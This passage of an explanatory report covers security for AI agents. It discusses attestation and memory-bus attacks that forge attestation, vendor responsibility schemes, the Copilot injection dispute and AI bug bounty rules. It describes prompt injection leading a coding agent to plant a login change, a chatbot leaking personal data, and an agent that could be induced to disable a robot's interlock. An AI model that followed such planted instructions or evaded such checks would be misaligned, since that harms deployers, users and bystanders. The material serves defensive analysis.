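An action-checking layer is an ordinary program that keeps its rules in files and its working data in memory. An administrator can edit those files, stop the program or read its memory. According to grith's threat model, an attacker who has taken over the user's account can do anything the user can, including stopping grith. Someone who holds the machine doesn't even need an account. They can move the disk to another computer, or start the machine with their own operating system, where the layer doesn't run.

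Makers of these layers therefore exclude physical access and administrator control, usually arguing that an attacker with either has already won. But the exclusion covers several different events, which need different defences from different people.

### A thief, a technician and a stolen password

Suppose a thief steals the laptop that the developer in the ticket example uses to run the coding agent. The disk holds the company's code, records of the agent's past sessions and probably a token for the code host. The company's IT department is responsible for encrypting the disk, which protects the files well if the laptop was off. If the laptop was running and unlocked, the operating system decrypts the files for the thief. The department therefore also needs to make the screen lock quickly and have a way to cancel the token.

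In a data centre, the customer can't guard the building, so the cloud company has to stop people from tampering with the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists Google's measures: armed guards, biometric access control, constant surveillance, six layers of physical access controls and the destruction of old storage media. These measures keep strangers out, but some technicians need to open the servers for their work, and disk encryption doesn't protect the data in a running server's memory from those technicians.

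An attacker who steals an administrator's password can be in another country, so guards don't help. Whoever manages the account has to protect it. The deployer manages the accounts for laptops and rented servers, and the cloud company manages the accounts that control the physical machines those servers run on. It helps to keep important keys in a security chip that uses them without releasing them. An attacker who controls the machine can still make the chip sign requests, but they can't copy the key and keep using it after the owner locks them out.

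### Checking a machine that someone else runs

A company that rents a server for its agent normally also has to trust the cloud company's administrators. Confidential computing is meant to remove that need. The processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that the cloud company's software never receives. This protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can hold a whole virtual machine. The administrators can still shut it down, but they can't read or alter its contents.

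The customer also needs to know which software is running in there. Remote attestation provides this in four steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected software.
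4. If they match, the customer sends the secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model.

NVIDIA offers a service that checks signed reports from both the graphics processor (GPU) and the main processor. This matters for agents because the model usually runs on a GPU, where the prompts would otherwise be exposed.

The protection can now run with little loss of speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), from the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with and without it. A well-configured system generated text 1–3% more slowly, but standard software without the right settings lost 30–40% of its speed. They measured only the slowdown and didn't test whether the protection works.

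### Omega's agents

Bodea and colleagues built Omega to run agents this way. A confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and a server can hold only about 500, so Omega puts many agents in one instead of giving each its own. It separates them using privilege levels that the processor enforces. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine below it, and the agents at the lowest. Agents have no network connection of their own, so their tool calls have to go through the policy engine.

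This design protects the action-checking layer from the agent and also from the cloud company's administrators, whom users of an ordinary layer have to trust. Omega attests to the virtual machine and also gives the user a signed report with each result. The report covers the model, the agent's code, the policy and the input, so the user can check that the cloud company didn't swap any of them.

In tests on simulated websites, agents took 7% longer per turn in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter but less isolated. The GPU's confidential mode slowed text generation by less than 3%. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of that work. Attesting the input and output adds about 0.2 seconds.

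However, the prototype lacked the privilege-level separation and trusted boot process the design relies on. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The speed figures are therefore probably about right, but the tests don't show how well the finished system would resist an attack.

Attestation also can't establish that an agent will behave well. If the coding agent in the ticket example ran on Omega, the attestation report would correctly identify the model and the code, but the model could still follow the stranger's instructions. Omega relies on its policies to prevent that. In the researchers' tests, the policies reduced the success rate of five kinds of attack from 90% or more to zero. However, the researchers had written each policy with the attack in mind, and one policy worked by asking the user.

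### Attacks on the memory bus

Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks and assumes that the hardware works. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three such attacks, showing how cheap they could be. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives access to protected data | Under €50 |
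| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory | Under $1,000 |

All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If the processor stores data m at address a using key k, the encrypted result is

c = E(k, a, m)

No input to this formula changes over time, so encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still tell when a value repeats. Intel's earlier protection for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 MB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger method to support up to 1 TB on servers.

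Chuang and colleagues used repeated values to steal a signing key. To sign a message, the program first fills a table with precomputed values. It then reads a secret number a few bits at a time and uses those bits to choose which table entry to fetch. The researchers recorded each entry's encrypted form, then matched the fetched values to the entries. Each match revealed more of the secret number, and with the whole number they could calculate the key.

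On Intel machines, researchers stole the key used to sign attestation reports. They could then forge a report stating that any software they liked was running in a protected environment when it had no protection. They got around NVIDIA's GPU protection without breaking it separately, by combining a forged Intel report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. A chat application for a language model then passed the check while running unprotected.

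A TEE.fail attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel and physical access to the machine to install the interposer. In a data centre, the operator is the party most likely to have both, and confidential computing was supposed to mean that customers didn't have to trust the operator. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says three.

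The Ritual engineer still considers it reasonable for most customers to rely on a large cloud company's guards. Several people would have to help or ignore it while someone attached equipment to a live server, and a government that wanted the data could instead serve the company with a secret legal demand. But forged attestation creates a risk that those guards can't reduce. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and offer the server to customers as a secure machine. This endangers deployers who send an agent's data to any machine with a valid attestation report, while those who rent directly from a large cloud company are fairly safe.

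### What the chip makers promise

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication that already put such attacks outside the protection of its memory encryption. It didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it noted that an integrity-checking mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology.

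NVIDIA excludes physical attacks too, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article that CCStartup reposted. The article criticises all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent. It also notes that they promote the technology for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a top threat.

Customers can easily miss such an exclusion when they buy from a company that builds on the chips. In June 2026, eight months after TEE.fail, Asad and Grunseid listed "someone with physical access" among the people who can read an unprotected model's data, then wrote that confidential computing "closes this gap." By contrast, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about AI models, explicitly excludes memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs.

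AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD provided mitigations anyway. AMD may have responded differently from Intel because it could address this attack with updates, whereas Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

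Other attacks from 2026 don't need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. They needed only administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a cloud operator can do remotely. With the secret, an attacker can forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw they exploited. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

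That reply is hard for a customer to accept, because AMD designed this protection for customers who don't trust the host, so this attacker is in scope. The customer can't rely on the latest update either, because the operator can reinstall old firmware, steal the secret and forge a report that shows the new version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this protection, so a deployer can at least ask for a newer processor.

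### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and confirms that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't establish who has the machine. Intel addresses this with ownership endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a certificate containing the server's unique identifier. A customer can then check that an attestation report comes from a machine that a particular company, such as a cloud provider, has vouched for. AMD offers registered cloud companies a similar feature.

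*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation issue the certificates. The check adds about five milliseconds. It would stop the attacker who extracts a key from a server at home, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, and no trusted organisation has signed that identifier.

But in TEE Anchor, Sakurai doesn't consider attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for securing those machines. However many layers of cryptography the customer adds, security still depends on someone keeping unauthorised people away from the hardware. Confidential computing is still worth having, because without it the customer also has to trust every administrator and program on the host.

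### Agents that move things

When an agent controls a robot, the people near the machine need protection from the agent. Microsoft gives the example of a warehouse robot whose agent asks to move it to a location where a person is standing. The Agent Governance Toolkit approves the move because the policy allows it. The toolkit has no information about where people are, so it can't detect the danger.

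Having a supervisor approve each move would help only partly, because someone could step into the robot's path after the approval. The robot has to keep checking while it moves. Microsoft notes that real-time control typically requires a response in under 10 milliseconds. The toolkit can evaluate a rule in that time, but its identity checks, trust scores and logging may take too long.

An interlock does this job by stopping the robot when, for example, a sensor detects a person or someone opens a gate. The toolkit has no interlocks, force limits or hardware kill switches. Microsoft refers developers to systems that comply with ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people. It suggests using the toolkit for decisions that don't depend on the robot's surroundings, such as blocking a command to arm a mechanism.

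The company that installs the robot has to make sure the interlock works whatever command the robot receives. The agent shouldn't have a tool that can disable the interlock or raise its force limits. If it has one, a planted instruction could get the agent to remove the protection and then move the robot, and the toolkit would approve both steps if the policy allowed them.

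## How published schemes divide responsibility for an agent

Vendors and industry bodies have published several schemes that divide security work among the parties that build and run an AI system. A deployer could use one to find out who should handle a threat that an action-checking layer excludes, but the answer would depend on the scheme. The schemes largely agree on who should make the model harder to manipulate, but disagree on who is responsible for what the agent does.

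Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model extends the division used in cloud computing. It has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on the model, and the way people use the application. Microsoft secures more of these layers when the customer buys a more finished product. A customer who rents machines and brings its own model must secure the model and everything built on it. A customer who builds on Microsoft's hosted models secures the application and its use. A customer who subscribes to a finished product such as Copilot still manages who uses it and with what data. Microsoft also has a separate responsibility model for agents.

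CoSAI's framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It divides these into components and calls for exactly one accountable party for each. The Cloud Security Alliance starts from a catalogue of 247 control objectives, which it had already divided among a cloud provider, a model provider, an orchestration service provider, an application provider and the customer. Agent 3SRM adds an agent owner, who is accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability.

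AWS, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have published looser guidance. When CoSAI released its framework in May 2026, it noted that AWS had no shared responsibility model for AI, and AWS gives design advice instead. Anthropic explains how the model, harness, tools and environment can each fail, but doesn't say who is responsible for any of them. The Frontier Model Forum mostly lists what each kind of party "can" do, without committing any of them to do it.

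The schemes use different names for similar parties, so the table uses the same names for all of them. "Agent platform" means the supplier of the framework or hosted service that a developer builds the agent on.

| Scheme | Model's resistance to attack | Tool permissions | Agent identity | Network isolation | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft, unless the customer brings its own model | Whoever builds the application | Customer, using Microsoft's identity service | Microsoft runs the network, customer configures it | Customer |
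| CoSAI | Model provider | Application developer | Deployer | Infrastructure operator | Changes with the agent's autonomy |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Split among five roles | Split among five roles | Split among five roles | Split among five roles | Agent owner |
| AWS | AWS, for agents it sells | Whoever assembles the agent | Deployer, through its existing access system | Whoever assembles the agent, on AWS's infrastructure | Whoever assembles the agent |
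| Anthropic | Anthropic, without a guarantee | Customer | No owner named | Customer | Every party |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model provider | Deployer and user | Open question | Deployer | No single owner |

### The model and the network

The schemes disagree least about who is responsible for resisting attacks. Microsoft expects whoever runs the AI platform to filter harmful inputs, including jailbreaks, and builds such filters into its hosted models and finished products. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for how susceptible the base model is to prompt injection, and requires it to document known weaknesses in the model card, a published description of the model and its test results. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but warns customers that these measures don't guarantee protection.

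The schemes stop agreeing when a company runs an open-weight model itself, like the bank discussed earlier. Under Microsoft's scheme, the bank has to do the filtering because it runs the platform. In one table, CoSAI keeps the model provider accountable for the guardrails built into the model, even when the customer runs it on rented machines. But elsewhere it gives such a customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior." The bank can test the model's behaviour, but it can't govern training data that another company chose and may never have published.

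Assigning jailbreaks to the model's provider also leaves open who should handle other common attacks. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* summarises figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which cover 90 days of attacks on AI systems in Microsoft's cloud. Jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass safety measures made up 16% of the observed attack activity, while malicious links that passed through the outputs of models and tools made up 52%. Responsibility for stopping such a link could fall to the tool that returned it, the model that repeated it or the application that displayed it. The figures include only what Microsoft detected, so the true proportions may differ.

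The schemes differ on network isolation mainly in how much the customer has to do. CoSAI makes the cloud company accountable for the computing infrastructure and for keeping its customers' programs apart. Microsoft advises customers to set up private networks that control outgoing traffic, so a customer who ignores this may not have that control. The Frontier Model Forum expects deployers to sandbox their agents.

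CoSAI's responsibility tables have no separate row for egress control. It could fall under computing infrastructure, which belongs to the cloud company, or under the security of the application's connections, which belongs to the developer. This matters because a network filter alone couldn't stop the Claude Cowork theft.

### Tool permissions and agent identity

AWS is the most specific about where to enforce tool permissions. Because a model can't reliably enforce access limits itself, AWS wants fixed rules outside the agent to set which tools it can call, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. AWS calls this a "security box" and wants every interaction between the agent and the outside world to pass through it, much as Anderson required of a reference monitor. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, AWS leaves final responsibility for an agent's permissions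 and behaviour with whoever assembles the system.

CoSAI divides responsibility among more parties. The application developer is accountable for plugins and data connections, the agent platform supplies the permission mechanism, and the deployer sets the business rules. But CoSAI is inconsistent about who is mainly responsible for making tool calls safe. Its list of roles gives the agent platform "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution, with the developer in support, while its table of application components makes the developer accountable for the application's safety systems, with the agent platform in support. After a dangerous tool call, the developer and the platform provider could each cite CoSAI to argue that the other should have blocked it.

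Identity matters because it connects the records of companies that each handle one part of a task. In the ticket example, the harness, the ticketing company's tool server and the code host each handle a credential, and whoever controls a credential can limit or cancel it. TecnoAndroid compared the schemes from Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, AWS and Anthropic, and found that only two assign ownership of the agent's identity, which they divide differently.

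In its row for general identity and access management, CoSAI makes the deployer accountable and expects the cloud company to do the work. AWS specialists and the SANS Institute, in guidance that Help Net Security summarised, start from the user's permissions instead. If a person can't open a record in the company's ordinary software, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to either. This limits what the agent can read but doesn't help anyone distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

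The Cipher Brief's *AI Agents Need Accountability That Travels With Them* reports that Anthropic wants each running agent to have a unique cryptographic identifier that lasts as long as the agent does and appears in logs and access requests. Anthropic has not settled who should issue the identifier. The Frontier Model Forum lists agent identity as an open problem because standards such as OAuth assume predictable software and a single authenticated party.

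Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already gives agents their own entries in a company's directory. But TecnoAndroid reports that when such an agent acts on a user's behalf, Microsoft's software attributes risky activity to the user. An access policy aimed at the agent doesn't cover those requests. A coding agent that works for a developer would often be in this position.

Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Only 36% of their organisations gave agents dedicated identities, while 43% used shared or generic accounts and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Organisations often used several of these arrangements at once.

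### An injected chatbot with four accountable parties

CoSAI illustrates its framework with a customer-service chatbot that is connected to a database of personal data. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot reveals some of the data. CoSAI holds four parties accountable, each for a different control:

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documentation of its known weaknesses |
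| Cloud or AI platform | Isolation that limits how far the damage can spread |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on the chatbot's access to data |
| Deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and responding to the incident |

Without such a division, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud company its customer, and the application team the model's limitations. All three could be right, so the argument can go on for a long time. With the division, investigators can ask which controls failed and who has to repair each one. The model provider can then accept that its model followed the injection and still dispute that the chatbot should have had access to the data.

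The division of responsibility between the developer and the deployer is less clear. CoSAI writes that the developer's controls should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data, but it also makes the deployer accountable for defining what the chatbot may access. If the deployer asked for a chatbot that could look up orders and the developer connected it to complete customer records, the developer's control failed. But if the deployer asked for access to complete records, the developer did what the deployer wanted. The two companies can only settle which of these happened if someone wrote the request down.

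CoSAI also assigns accountability for each kind of text that enters a prompt. The customer is accountable for what users type. For documents that the application retrieves, the customer is accountable if it rents bare infrastructure, the application developer is accountable if the customer bought a finished product, and accountability is "Shared" if the customer builds on a hosted platform. The shared case breaks CoSAI's rule of one accountable party where deployers badly need it, because retrieved documents are a common route for indirect prompt injection.

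### Autonomy and accountability

An agent's behaviour is harder to assign than its tools or its network because it results from everything else: the model, the instructions, the tools and whatever the agent happens to read. CoSAI's answer depends on how much freedom the agent has, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Start or approve every action | The user or deployer |
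| 2–3 | Approve a plan, or watch the agent work | The application developer |
| 4–5 | Handle exceptions, or review the work afterwards | The application developer and the agent platform |

This shift makes sense because a person who reads a report the next day can't reasonably answer for each action the way someone who approves every action can. Without that approval, the agent's conduct depends mostly on the guardrails that the developer and the agent platform built.

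The scale also creates an odd incentive, because a user who tires of approving every action and turns off the prompts shifts accountability for the agent's behaviour from their employer to the companies that made the agent. CoSAI limits this by keeping the deployer accountable for a highly autonomous agent's operating boundaries. It also asks organisations to record the level of each agent at level 3 or above and review it every quarter. But a coding agent's level may change several times in an afternoon as its user changes settings.

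Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance avoid this problem by making one party accountable. According to TecnoAndroid, Microsoft's scheme for agents makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions whether the customer rents machines, builds on a platform or buys a finished product. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they require the least security work and expertise from the customer.

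AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also sorts agents by their freedom to act. The lowest of its four scopes covers systems that a person starts and that can't change anything on their own. However, AWS uses the scopes to set how strict controls should be, not to shift accountability between companies.

The disagreement is over whether accountability should fall on whoever decides to give an agent freedom or on whoever can shape how the agent uses it. The deployer makes that decision, while the model provider and the developer have most of the ability to shape the agent's behavior. One company might fill all these roles for a simple product, but this is rarely the case for agents.

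### Verdicts on the support ticket

To see the practical effect in the ticket example, suppose the software company bought its coding agent from a vendor that makes both the application and the harness, and that the developer lets the agent work without approval.

| Scheme | Who answers for the login change | What it expects of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The software company | The vendor should inspect text that the application adds to the prompt |
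| CoSAI | The vendor | The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility, and the company for the limits it set |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The software company, presumably, as agent owner | Each supply-chain role answers for its own controls |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody in particular | The model provider works on injection defences, and the company restricts permissions and keeps logs |

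Under CoSAI's framework, the agent would probably be at level 4, since it works without supervision on a limited kind of task. The application developer and the agent platform would share accountability, but here both are the same vendor. If the company had built the agent itself with someone else's agent framework, it would share accountability with that framework's maker. The company would then also be accountable for the missing guardrails, even though the attack was the same.

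The Cloud Security Alliance's verdict depends less on such details. The agent's owner would remain accountable even if the vendor's inspection had failed or the ticketing company's tool server had returned the wrong ticket. The alliance also defines chains of accountability for agents that delegate work, so the owner would still be accountable if the coding agent had passed the login change to a helper agent.

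The Frontier Model Forum counts suppliers of tools and harnesses among the parties that share responsibility, but its list of roles describes only what they supply and gives them no security task. Yet the forum calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it. In the ticket example, the harness handles both the stranger's text and the proposed edits, so its maker is unusually well placed to connect them.

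TecnoAndroid uses a very similar example and looks at how vendors divide the work in practice. Claude Code scans tool results before the model reads them, and in its automatic mode a classifier blocks actions that hostile content seems to have caused. OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub have comparable safeguards. But the vendors' interfaces and terms of use leave responsibility with the user.

The services around the agent also leave much of the responsibility to others. The MCP specification leaves validation to the software that connects to a tool server. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. Atlassian, which makes ticketing software, treats using such connections with its products as the customer's choice. GitHub accepts an upload with a valid token unless the customer has set a rule that protects the main version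 of the code. By default, that rule doesn't apply to administrators.

These terms are closer to Microsoft's verdict than to CoSAI's. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and regulation, so its framework alone won't make a vendor accept responsibility for the login change. CoSAI recommends that organisations ask for contract clauses covering the results of fully autonomous agents. A large company may be able to negotiate one, but an individual developer with a monthly subscription almost certainly can't.

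### One accountable party

CoSAI's rule relies on a distinction from project management. Whoever is responsible for a task does it, and whoever is accountable answers for whether it gets done. Several parties can be responsible, but only one should be accountable. For example, the cloud company may run the software that checks identities while the deployer remains accountable for who has access.

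At first, the rule seems to conflict with the usual advice to protect an agent with several overlapping defences. If the model provider, the developer and the deployer can all stop an injection, it seems wrong to make only one of them accountable. But the rule applies to each control, not to the whole threat. Let a(c) be the party accountable for control c. CoSAI requires a(c) to be exactly one party. If an attack gets past controls c₁ to cₙ, the accountable parties are

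{a(c₁), a(c₂), …, a(cₙ)}

In the chatbot case, this set has four members. Each can be fully accountable for its own control, so none can excuse a failure by saying another defence should have caught the attack. The rule therefore works well with overlapping defences.

It works less well for judging whether the controls are sufficient together. In the earlier example of a password uploaded to a code host, every party could perform its listed duties perfectly and still nobody would inspect the upload. CoSAI's rule would expose this gap if someone listed "inspect the contents of uploads" as a component, because it would have no owner. If the list contained only controls that the parties already operated, they could satisfy the rule without noticing the gap.

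CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule, which Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, summarises as "'Shared' is not a valid final answer." CoSAI lists responsibility for documents retrieved on a hosted platform as shared, and it explicitly shares accountability for behaviour at autonomy levels 4 and 5. Its list of required evidence also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. This is a weaker sign of inconsistency, because a layer contains many components and each could still have one owner.

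Sharing responsibility is a more serious problem at levels 4 and 5, because those agents act with the least supervision. CoSAI could try to divide behaviour into smaller components, much as it does at level 3, where the agent platform provides monitoring and enforcement and the developer configures them. This would settle who is responsible in many cases, such as when an enforcement mechanism ignores a correct setting, but not when the mechanism and settings both work as intended and the agent still causes harm through actions it was allowed to take.

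Analysts at theCUBE Research take the opposite view to CoSAI's general rule. They argue that agents distribute authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, so the industry needs shared accountability for the resulting decisions and outcomes. This describes the causes of an agent's behaviour well, but it could lead companies back to blaming one another.

A better solution is to assign controls by CoSAI's rule and make the Cloud Security Alliance's agent owner accountable for the outcome. The owner would then have a reason to check whether the controls are sufficient together, which no individual control owner has to do. This wouldn't release anyone else from responsibility, so the model provider would still have to answer for its model's weaknesses.

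This only works if the owner has some power over the agent. Microsoft wants a named person behind every agent: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." Mondaq asks what an organisation has to give that person for the role to be more than a name in an inventory. At a minimum, an owner would need to know what the agent can access and be able to reduce its permissions or stop it. In the ticket example, a manager without any of these powers could accept the blame for the login change but couldn't have prevented it.

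### How much to leave with the deployer

The best argument for leaving most duties with the deployer is that only the deployer knows what an action means for its business. TecnoAndroid gives the example of an agent deleting files from Google Drive. This could be sabotage or routine tidying, and the company that trained the model can't tell which. The same is true of the login change.

The deployer also chooses the combination of tools. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rule of thumb that an agent becomes especially dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. It can be safer to deny the agent at least one of these abilities. A ticketing company and a code host each supply part of the combination and may not know about each other.

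These arguments support making the deployer accountable for permissions, data and the decision to use an agent at all, but not for the model. A company that rents a closed model can't retrain it or inspect how it reaches a decision, so it has to rely on what the provider publishes, which varies greatly between providers. CoSAI's requirement that providers document their models' known weaknesses would help, because a deployer can only choose sensible permissions if it knows how often the model is likely to fail.

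Vendors also have an interest in a scheme that leaves the consequences to customers. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) criticizes AI vendors for often classifying real attacks as "social engineering" or user misuse instead of as flaws in their systems. It says this may be technically defensible but is increasingly untenable as AI spreads into browsers and programming tools. An attack can involve both a deceived user and a badly designed default setting, and only the vendor can change the default for everyone.

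The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) raises a more practical objection to Microsoft's position that customers own the outcomes of their agents' actions. It considers the position reasonable but not settled. Dividing responsibility works in cloud computing because companies understand their part and have built the teams and procedures to do it. They haven't had time to do this for agents, so a scheme could assign them duties they don't yet know how to perform.

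The Cloud Security Alliance's survey supports this objection. When an agent did something unintended, 28% of the organisations held security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% of respondents didn't know. In the ticket example, the party that a responsibility table lists as "the deployer" includes the developer who turned off the approval prompts, the IT department that manages the laptop and whoever decided to buy the agent. The software company would still have to decide which of them could restrict the agent's access to the login page.

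## What an exclusion settles in bug reports and in law

Suppose the software company in the ticket example reports the planted login change to its coding agent's vendor, and the vendor replies that prompt injection is out of scope. The vendor could mean that its product doesn't defend against injection, that it won't fix this case as a vulnerability, or that it isn't liable for the damage. Any of these can be true without the others, because different people decide them. Engineers decide what the product defends against, and the vendor's security team decides which reports count as vulnerabilities, under the vendor's own rules. Courts and regulators decide who is liable, and they treat a published threat model as evidence at most.

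Vendors often defend against attacks they won't treat as vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2025) explained how it protects its products against indirect prompt injection, which it considers a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input. But Microsoft doesn't class every successful injection as a vulnerability, which led to a public argument about Copilot, its AI assistant, in January 2026.

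### The Copilot dispute

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four issues in Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, they involved prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way to get forbidden file types past the upload filter, and the ability to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft ruled that none of them qualified as a vulnerability.

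According to Mynavi News, which summarised a BleepingComputer article of 6 January, Microsoft can consider a finding out of scope because it doesn't cross a security boundary, affects only the requester's own environment, or reveals only information that Microsoft doesn't consider sensitive. In Microsoft's assessment, Russell had made Copilot misbehave in his own session but hadn't reached anyone else's data or gained new permissions.

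Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. If one assistant can refuse them, Microsoft can't blame a weakness that all language models share. This is decent evidence that Microsoft could have checked Copilot's inputs better. But it doesn't answer Microsoft's point about harm, since a filter can be weak without letting anyone hurt another user.

Whether Microsoft was right depends on the purpose of each restriction. OWASP doesn't consider exposure of a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, but does see a risk if the prompt contains secrets or the application relies on the prompt to enforce rules. The commands ran in an isolated environment, so the important boundary was the isolation, and Russell didn't report breaking out of it.

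The upload filter is the hardest of these to judge. An employer may count on it to keep staff from giving certain files to Copilot. An employee who gets around the filter affects only their own session, but the employer still loses that control. Microsoft's test works best when the user and the customer are the same person, which they usually aren't in a business. Deployers can at least learn from the ruling that Microsoft doesn't treat the filter as a security boundary, so they shouldn't either.

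Microsoft treats some injections as serious vulnerabilities, and its published criteria rate an injection by what the attacker gains. The rating is "Critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user has to do something first, such as click a link.

In June 2026, TechRadar reported that Microsoft had given its maximum severity rating to a Copilot flaw that put a victim's email and files at risk after one click. The criteria suggest a lower rating for an attack that needs a click, but they also let Microsoft consider how easy the attack is. In August, Microsoft (2026) issued an advisory for a command-injection flaw in the web version of Copilot. That flaw has its own number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

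### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so its rules must specify which reports earn money. The table compares four sets of rules: those for the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March; those for Google's AI programme, as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* in October 2025; Anthropic's security policy, published in May 2026; and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026.

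| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns | Pays if a stranger's text makes a victim's agent do harm or leak data, and works at least half the time |
| Google | Excluded | Excluded if it only affects content; pays for attacks that change or steal a victim's data |
| Anthropic | Excluded from the security programme; a separate programme pays for some | Not mentioned by name |
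| Microsoft | Harmful content earns no Copilot bounty, but researchers can report it | Pays only if it has a security impact on someone other than the attacker |

The companies agree on jailbreaks and mostly agree that an injection matters when it harms somebody else. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's description of its most serious category, which covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact." By that standard, the planted login change could qualify in a product the programme covers.

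Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Second, Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it's difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. The second reason concerns fair competition and has no bearing on how dangerous jailbreaks are. The first is weak for a jailbreak that produces working malware, because the victims are outside the session.

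Anthropic and OpenAI avoid both problems by paying for a much narrower kind of jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and tests it on a fixed set of harmful biology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions. Participants in Anthropic's program must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even the jailbreaks the company has fixed, so a deployer learns little from the results.

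OpenAI requires a reported injection to work at least 50% of the time, so its reviewers can reproduce it. This threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that usually fails can still hijack many agents if the attacker sends it widely enough.

Microsoft asks researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who finds one can still send the harmful output to Microsoft as a content issue, though neither company's standing programme would pay for it.

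### Excluded from a bounty, but still being fixed

Some bounty exclusions mean the vendor is already working on the problem. In its May policy, Anthropic warned it would probably close reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because it was preparing a broader fix. Microsoft similarly excludes types of vulnerability for which it is investigating broad mitigations. A researcher whose report is closed for this reason might wrongly conclude that the vendor doesn't care about the flaw.

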